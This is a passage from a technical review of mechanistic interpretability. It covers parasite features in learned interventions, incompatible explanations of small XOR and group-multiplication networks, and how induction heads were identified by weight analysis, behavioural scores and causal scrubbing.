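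Two methods could each return a different one of these subsets. Both would pass an own-terms test, and they would have nothing in common by the component criterion. But this wouldn't show that the network has two mechanisms, because in all three models a subset's effect was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose four neurons each push the answer by 1.1, and a total push of 2 is enough to flip it. Any two of them can flip the answer, so two pairs with no neurons in common would each "cause" the flip, even though all four neurons contribute to the same total.

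The way the results vary with the model's confidence fits this reading. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles on which the original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Either way, a graded measure of the effect would be better than a flip for comparing two descriptions, because a flip doesn't show how large each group's effect was.

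Much of the effect was also unrelated to the intermediate answer and simply disrupted the right answer. When Yavuz filled the 12 neurons with values from a different riddle, the margin typically fell by 85 to 92%, compared with 152 to 189% (enough to reverse the preference) when the values came from the matching first-step question. The models are small and each was tested on at most 11 riddles, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger models.

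### Parasite features

All these interventions act on the network's own neurons. When a method learns which direction to intervene on, it can produce the expected effect through a connection that the network doesn't make. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and others, describes how this happens.

They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that is $-1$ for masculine subjects and $+1$ for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. In particular, the subject's gender has no influence on whether the verb is singular or plural.

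Let $g$ be the activation of the gender neuron and $n$ the activation along a direction that controls the verb, with "are" when $n$ is positive and "is" when it is negative. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have singular subjects, so suppose that $n = -0.5$ for each. Now let a learned map pick out the direction halfway between the two axes, $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$, and copy its value from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man:

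| Sentence and intervention | $g$ | $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, unchanged | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman, unchanged | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with $g$ and $n$ both copied from the woman sentence | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with only $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ copied | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The effect in the last row occurs because the direction picks up the difference between the sentences from $g$ and transfers half of it to $n$. It could be mistaken for evidence that a feminine subject makes the verb plural. One direction separates the inputs, another changes the output, and the map connects them. The team calls the result a parasite feature.

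In general, such an intervention has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w,$$

where the base is the sentence being changed and the source is the one supplying the value. The intervention reads the difference between them along $r$ and writes it along $w$. If the map is a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, as in the table. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write mainly along another, and they can amplify the difference on the way. The team proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, even if the two are at right angles. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, chiefly that the inputs lie far enough apart to make up for the lack of amplification.

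They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear change to two of the resulting coordinates. The first experiment tested the false rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. The maps had strong effects in Pythia-1b, the main model. In one layer of Qwen2-1.5B, intervening with such a map multiplied the odds of the verb form the rule predicts by about 17, compared with about 4.5 for a plain rotation. For comparison, an intervention on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b multiplied the odds by about 74. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, which may mean rotations can find parasite features too.

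The second experiment is more worrying because it tested a rule somebody might believe. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one into the tens because the ones digits sum to more than 9. If Llama 3.1 8B does the same, replacing its carry variable with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases.

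Two checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the team found. First, they trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible way of adding turns a carry into a change of 7. Second, they deleted the two-dimensional space that the original map had found, which lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%.

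Neither check is conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part and Llama might still represent the carry non-linearly. But if two methods had both reported the carry variable using maps like these, their agreement would be weak evidence that it exists.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a subspace, which means copying some directions of a component's activations from another input and leaving the rest unchanged. They showed that this can have the intended effect on the output by activating a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use for those inputs. They called this an interpretability illusion.

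The illusion combines a direction that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. Patching along a direction between them turns the difference along the first into movement along the second. In the indirect-object task, patching a single direction in an MLP layer outside the circuit changed the predictions, while patching the entire layer did not. The third and fourth rows of the table above show the same pattern, in which copying more information has less effect. This pattern is a useful warning sign and is easy to check for.

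Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its patches. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of Makelov et al.'s paper, so the two sides' views were close on some points.

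The two-unit network illustrates one part of the objection. The $a$ axis lies halfway between $s$ and $d$, and the output doesn't depend on $d$, so a patch to $a$ always moves the activations partly along a direction with no effect. Yet $a$ is one of the two numbers that the network adds. An explanation therefore isn't false just because its patches partly use a direction with no effect.

*Parasite Features* accepts this point and treats the illusions as a special case of a different fault, which is joining two directions that the network handles independently. This account is better because it also covers directions that the network uses for other purposes. Its weakness is that the team defines "independently" only informally. An informal definition is enough for gender and verb number, which are clearly unrelated in English. But with the carry, the dispute is about whether the network connects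 the two directions, so the team needed further checks.

### Making the test harder to pass

Two methods have found the same mechanism only if their descriptions predict the same effects for every intervention in a stated set. If the predictions differ for any of these interventions, at least one description is wrong about the network. This condition isn't sufficient, because a parasite feature can meet it even with a linear map, and any algorithm that solves the task can be made to meet it if the map is unrestricted.

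Testing a map on interventions that were not used to fit it helps only if the new interventions differ in kind. The parasite features passed tests on sentences and sums that were not in the maps' training data. In another experiment by the same team, a map made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama classified it as positive or negative, and this worked for nouns and adjectives absent from the training set. The carry feature was exposed by a different kind of intervention, such as deleting it or trying to make it produce an absurd effect.

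A control should also match the content of the claim. The 12 capital neurons passed the usual comparison with random neurons, but Yavuz recommends also substituting values from other inputs of the same type. The absurd additions are a similar control. If a method can link the carry to a change of 7 as easily as to a change of 10, its success with 10 is not informative.

Researchers can also intervene on whatever an explanation leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including circuits, a gas and a small transformer. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected two of the six subtle errors that the researchers planted, while their own measure detected all six. Their measure averages the mismatch between the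 explanation and the system over sampled interventions, some of which add noise to variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without that noise, it missed two errors.

This safeguard matters when comparing methods, because one description may omit parts that the other includes. In the network with $y = \max(a,b)$, raising $b$ above $a$ would refute the claim that $b$ does nothing. But Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived map can still pass their test.

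The number of interventions needed to detect an error in an explanation depends mainly on how rare the error is. Méloux and colleagues gave an explanation of a transformer that ranks tokens. The explanation is wrong only when the first token is the smallest, which happens in one in ten sequences of length ten. By their calculation, about 25 interventions are enough to detect this error with 95% probability, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

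Asiaee deals with the remaining uncertainty by treating each test as a sample from a population. The researcher states a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, gives each trial a score between 0 and 1, and estimates the average score over both distributions. If the number of trials $n$ is fixed in advance, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

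$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 738 trials. It isn't valid when researchers keep checking the results and stop once the results look good, as they often do. Asiaee therefore also provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. A version that adapts to the variability of the scores often needs far fewer trials.

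A claim that two networks have the same effects under intervention is incomplete without the distribution of interventions, because agreement can depend on it. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested the simplified version by swapping internal values between images. The two networks gave the same answer 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

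A precise estimate may still fail to separate two explanations. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the activations of sets of heads on corrupted indirect-object prompts and measured how much of the normal preference for the right name came back. A set of 3 heads recovered 96.4% and a set of 13 recovered 97.2%, so this measure barely distinguishes them. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out a contrived map. With enough trials, the map that turns a carry into a change of 7 would receive a certificate for high accuracy too.

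## Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Two explanations of one network can both pass every test and still contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe either different algorithms or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The shared aim matters because philosophers who accept several explanations of one thing usually mean explanations that answer different questions.

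The idea of identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for its parameters. By analogy, explanations are identifiable if only one can meet a given set of standards.

### Enumerating explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively.

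They first tried every combination of neurons and connections, running each one as a network in its own right, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A reading counted as valid only if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates that fed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

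They also started from an algorithm and searched for a place where this network might carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR, matched the intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and tested each match with interchange interventions. Both algorithms had matches with perfect accuracy, 159 in total, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

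Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights, also have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is little evidence of what happens when the whole network is large.

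The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also assumes that explanations need not be unique, but reports that its own circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### How one circuit gets two readings

A hand-built network for XOR shows how a conflict can arise. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and it computes

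$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 2b - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each hidden unit takes three values, so the border between "false" and "true" can go in two places. The unit computes OR if only 0 counts as false, and AND if 1 does too. The network can therefore be read as computing "OR but not AND" with $h_1$ as OR and $h_2$ as AND, or with $h_1$ as AND and $h_2$ as OR. Both readings fit all four inputs and give the same algorithm, but they swap the roles of the two units.

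An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. For example, we can run the network with both inputs at 0 but set $h_1$ to 1, the value it has when exactly one input is 1. The output becomes 3, which counts as true if the cutoff is one half. This matches the first reading, under which OR is now true and AND is false. Under the second reading, the output should be false, because $h_1 = 1$ means that AND is still false and the value of $h_2$ means that OR is false as well. The first reading also passes every other swap.

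Interventions will not settle every conflict between explanations, since all 159 matches in the XOR network passed them. But some of those matches may be compatible. If the first hidden layer computes a value and the second carries it forward, an explanation that locates the value in the first layer and one that locates it in the second can both be right.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

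Researchers have run into a similar conflict, without looking for one, in networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The main example here, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. The network receives two rearrangements and must pick their product out of the 120. It has one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on one input to a number that depends on the other, then applies ReLU.

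Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For $S_5$, the most obvious one is a 5×5 matrix with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if the rearrangement moves object $i$ to place $j$, and zeros elsewhere. On their account, the network looks up matrices for its inputs $x$ and $y$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each possible answer $z$ by

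$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $z$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Their main network used two irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller representations. The "sign" representation is $+1$ for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ for the rest. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices, obtained from the 5×5 matrices by removing the direction in which all five entries are equal. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The evidence was weaker in the hidden layer. In the neurons tied to the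 standard representation, only 11.3% of the variance matched the product's matrix, while most of the rest matched the matrices of the separate inputs.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded instead that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular coset. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is. Combining all of its members with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

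Suppose the rearrangement done first moves object 1 to place $k$. The combination moves object 1 to place 5 only if the second rearrangement moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 5. Let the first input contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on $k$. Let the second contribute the negative of the number assigned to the place whose object it moves to place 5. The contributions cancel exactly when the two places match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and raises the scores of answers outside the coset. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

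In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, over 99.2% of the hidden neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, and most were almost perfectly so. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is just multiplication by 1 or −1. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this, and they argued that the representation account does not.

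### Same recipe, different weights

Stander and colleagues trained their own networks, 128 for $S_5$ and 100 for rearrangements of six objects. They say that Chughtai and colleagues studied "the exact same model and setting", which is true of the design. The $S_5$ networks had the same layer sizes as the originals and were trained on the same share of the multiplication table for the same 250,000 steps. But Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks trained from different random starting points learn different representations, so the two teams could in principle have been looking at different mechanisms.

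A third team's work makes that unlikely. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on $S_5$ with somewhat different settings. Every network they examined had neurons that both kept to one representation and concentrated on cosets. The disagreement is therefore about how to interpret patterns that occur together.

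### What the two accounts share

For the standard representation, the accounts are closer than they look. An entry of the 5×5 matrix is 1 exactly when the rearrangement moves a given object to a given place. A coset test checks the same condition, so the 25 matrix entries equal the results of the 25 tests. Multiplying two of these matrices means checking, for each object and destination, whether some intermediate place $k$ links them, which the coset neuron also checks. The scores also agree. The trace in the standard representation equals the number of objects that $z$ and the right answer send to the same place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2.

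The coset and representation accounts are not equivalent in general. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and the cosets of most subgroups involve several representations. Each account also leaves something out. The coset account does not determine which numbers a neuron should use, since 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would cancel just as well as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The standard representation requires the five numbers to add up to zero, which rules out the first set. The representation account does not explain how ReLU could multiply matrices.

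Wu and colleagues filled both gaps with one observation. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a finite set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, spaced evenly in four dimensions. Take two vectors $u$ and $v$ from the set and a fixed vector $p$. Up to scaling, a neuron's weights for the two inputs and for a possible answer $z$ are

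$$w_1(x) = u^\top \rho(x)\,p, \qquad w_2(y) = -p^\top \rho(y)\,v, \qquad w_{\text{out}}(z) = -u^\top \rho(z)\,v.$$

Each pair $(u, v)$ has a neuron, and all of these neurons share the same $p$. Their weights come from the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Because each rearrangement only shuffles the five vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$ can each take only five values, which produces the coset pattern. The right answer gets the highest score because the neurons that would lower its score are off.

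Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both of the earlier properties must have the form of $w_1$. For one input to one neuron, their account is therefore exactly the two earlier observations combined. Their account also describes how the neurons work together. This explains why networks learn the standard four-dimensional irreducible representation of $S_5$ much more often than the only other one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation's smallest set of vectors has five members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other representation's smallest set has ten, so its circuit needs 100.

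Later theoretical work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyses a similar network that squares its activations instead of using ReLU. It proves that, with probability one, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), with weights aligned across layers. The theorem does not establish that the vectors fall into a finite set that the group permutes, which would produce cosets.

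### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and the results matched their expectations. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

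| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

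Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$, and in Wu and colleagues' account the $t/2$ terms cancel when summed over all the neurons. The replacement then roughly doubles what is left, which makes a correct network more confident. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results were little evidence for it.

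### Comparing explanations by what they prove

Wu and colleagues also compared the accounts with a test that Gross and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that if an explanation captures how a network works, it should help someone prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. An explanation does well if the proof guarantees high accuracy and takes little computation.

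The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, work out a margin by which the idealised network is sure to favour the right answer.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must be right on every pair counted in step 4. Because the program checks the explanation against the weights, a bad explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, only a low one, often 0%.

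For a network with $m$ hidden neurons and a group $G$ with $|G|$ members, trying every input takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$. The proofs need only $m|G|^2$, because the explanation removes the need to run the network on every pair. The average results over 100 networks trained on $S_5$ were:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| coset account | 0% | not reported |
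| account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4% is an average of guarantees that were close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. On inspection, 45% of the networks did not fit the account. In some, $p$ varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs $(u, v)$ were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55% was 91.7%. For another group, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, 78% of the networks did not fit the account.

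A high guarantee is strong evidence, since the explanation has to hold closely enough for every input it covers. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to turn the informal explanation into a proof, and the proof assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves open. The coset account leaves a lot open, so a 0% guarantee may show only that it is incomplete. The method also favours explanations with neat algebra. Nobody can yet list a language model's inputs, let alone write down an idealised network close enough to the real one.

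### Deciding a conflict

When two accounts conflict, one may be wrong. To show this, researchers need a case where the accounts predict different results, such as the swap that refuted one reading of the hand-built XOR network.

Alternatively, both accounts may be partial views of a third. The evidence for this is an account that implies the earlier observations and also explains something neither of the others could. The group-multiplication dispute mostly fits this description. Both teams' observations held up, and the number of vectors in each set explained which representations networks prefer. But some of their stronger claims were wrong. Stander and colleagues had attributed the concentration on single representations to the cosets, yet a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several representations. The question is still open for the networks that departed from the third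 account.

The tests may also be unable to decide between two explanations. If two redundant components, like the name-copying heads discussed earlier, are exactly identical, swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no test could favour a circuit with one over a circuit with the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two smallest explanations. For identical components, weakening the claim to "either one does the job" removes the conflict.

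Preferring simpler explanations did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it would be right to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They think stricter standards from causal abstraction are more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

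On a pragmatic view, it doesn't matter that incompatible explanations pass the same tests, because an explanation is good if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, and several explanations can do both. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. They also interpret the dispute over interpretability illusions in terms of this view, because one defence of the disputed method was that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

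The pragmatic view works best when the explanations predict the same results for any change someone might make to the network. The two readings of the hand-built XOR network both predict its normal outputs, but someone who wanted to turn OR off would change $h_1$ on one reading and $h_2$ on the other, and only changing $h_1$ would have the expected effect. An engineer who wants to control the network therefore has a practical reason to choose between the readings.

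Accepting this view also means giving up the claim, which many researchers want to make, that a network really implements a particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this claim needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. The claim that two methods found the same mechanism needs equally specific evidence. If both explanations predict well and allow control, they could still be incompatible, like two of the 45,543 readings of one small XOR network.

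## Induction heads under five kinds of method

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers have found such heads by analysing weights, by scoring behaviour, by testing and searching for circuits, by learning new units for attention layers, and by studying training and parameters. Nearly all of them use the name "induction head", but they apply it on different grounds, so the name doesn't show which of the four criteria a result meets.

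### Marking, matching and copying

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each position. When the query at one position matches the key at another, the head attends to that second position and copies information from its value to the first.

The standard account of induction uses two heads in different layers. Take the sequence A B C D A. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and leaves a mark recording the token there. In the later layer, the induction head uses the current token, A, as its query and these marks as its keys:

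| Position | Token | Mark left by the earlier head | Match with the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "after B" | no |
| 4 | D | "after C" | no |
| 5 | A | "after D" | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there and copies B by raising its logit. The rule works for any A and B. For example, GPT-style models split "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". Once a text has mentioned the Dursleys, an induction head can complete the next "Durs" with "ley", even if the model never saw the name in training.

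### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, after analysing the weights of small attention-only transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) summarises that analysis and builds on it.

In such a model, one can multiply weight matrices to see what a route through the network does to every possible token, without running the model on any text. Suppose a head attends to token $s$, and let $C_{ts}$ be the resulting change in the logit of token $t$. If the head copies, the diagonal entries of $C$, where $t = s$, should be large and positive. The researchers summarised $C$ by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying but don't prove it,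 since a matrix can copy most tokens and suppress a few.

A second matrix describes the matching step. It compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, and it should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. In the small models from the 2021 work, every induction head had both a matching matrix of this kind, fed by a previous-token head, and a copying matrix. This is unusually direct evidence for a causal graph because it comes from the network's parameters. But the group could not do the same analysis on models with MLP layers.

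The first version also made the graph look simpler than it was, because a software bug had affected the group's measurements of which heads feed into which. The corrected measurements still showed the route through the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Scoring behaviour and removing heads

The 2021 work had used "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to appear together. To study larger models, Olsson and colleagues needed a definition that didn't depend on the weights. They show the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test demanding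 because statistics about which words usually go together don't help.

This made the induction head a functional role, so any head that behaves in the right way qualifies, regardless of how it produces that behavior. The group could then look for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and track them through training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared induction heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it receives more text. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared during that period.

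Two experiments made the link more than a coincidence. In the first, the group changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \alpha\,k_j + (1-\alpha)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns a value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each head. On the standard account, the earlier head is needed only to supply the previous token, so a network that gets it for free should manage with one layer. One-layer models did then go through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it sooner. This supports the causal graph, although it compares networks trained separately.

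In the second experiment, the group ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head, and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and rated the evidence there as correlational. They were also cautious about small models with MLPs, where some in-context learning could come from heads and MLPs working together.

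Researchers applied the behavioural scores and the weight analysis to the same heads in the same small attention-only models, and the results agreed. This is the clearest recovery of the mechanism. Both methods produce a list of attention heads, so researchers could compare them directly.

The larger models are different. Three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model show how much the behavioural definition lets in:

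| What the head does on ordinary text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| repeats earlier text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| links words to their translations in English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| finds earlier examples of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third head worked on lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the phrase combined a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. On random tokens, it matched prefixes better than the head that repeats text word for word. The test therefore shows that a head can do literal induction, but not whether that is its main function. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the more abstract heads use the same design with richer matching, but they could not reverse-engineer them.

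### One role, two causal graphs

A head can also pass the behavioural test through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use positions instead of marks. In the sequence A B C D A, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position, 1, to position 5. The induction head then adds one to the copied position and attends to position 2, which holds B.

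Both versions predict B, and the last head attends to the same place in both, so prefix-matching and copying scores cannot distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps, where the crucial information is at position 2 and affects the key in the first version, but is at position 5 and affects the query in the second.

Interventions could distinguish the two versions. Changing the mark at position 2 from "after A" to "after C" would stop the first version from finding a match there, while the second would still predict B. Changing the stored position from 1 to 3 would make the second version attend to position 4 and predict D, but wouldn't affect the first, which doesn't use the stored position.

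The two versions meet the causal-graph criterion if their details are merged into the graph "an earlier head helps a later head find what followed A, and the later head copies it". They don't meet it if the graph also tracks where the intermediate information sits. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained could not use the second version, because they don't add position information to the residual stream, so this is a difference between networks. It still matters for recoveries, because many later studies of induction heads used GPT-2.

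### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, designed *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to test a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies which internal values one could swap without harming the network's performance. The test makes all those swaps together and measures how much worse the network performs.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and computes whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. If so, on the input (5, 6, 7) one can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. One can also replace the output of any component not in the explanation with its value on any input.

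Formally, an explanation consists of the network's computational graph $G$, a smaller graph $I$ that interprets it, and a map that sends each node of $I$ to a node of $G$ and preserves the arrows. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input $x$ at random.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and that $I$ includes, pick another input that gives the corresponding node of $I$ the same value as $x$ does. Compute that component on the new input by repeating the procedure from there.
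3. For the components that $I$ leaves out, use their activations on a random input.
4. Compute the current component from these mixed values.

The scrubbed performance is the average over many runs. Causal scrubbing shuffles values inside the circuit as well as outside it, whereas the usual ablation affects only what is outside. Scrubbing can therefore detect when an explanation has the right parts but is wrong about what information they carry.

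Causal scrubbing still covers only part of the intervention criterion, because it makes only swaps that should change nothing. The criterion also calls for swaps that should change the answer, such as replacing Texas with California in the Dallas example. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can pass an incomplete explanation. For instance, an explanation can look better than it is if it leaves out a component that works against the right answer, like the negative name movers.

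### What the simple account recovered

Redwood applied the test to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The team picked out two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first by looking at their attention patterns. They used web text that ended in tokens for which induction tends to beat simple statistics about pairs of words. As *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports, the model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The score for an explanation with scrubbed loss $L$ is the share of this gap that it recovers:

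$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

The simple account makes three claims about the induction heads. Their queries depend only on the current token, their keys depend only on what the previous-token head brings from one position back, and their values depend only on the token being copied. Redwood tested the claims separately and together, then loosened the account step by step:

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
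|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| also allows the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| also treats three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

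The third row is the most informative about how the heads work. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mrs Durs", both " D" and "urs" match the earlier name, and the heads apparently use both matches. This agrees with the corrected weight analysis of a different two-layer model, in which some induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

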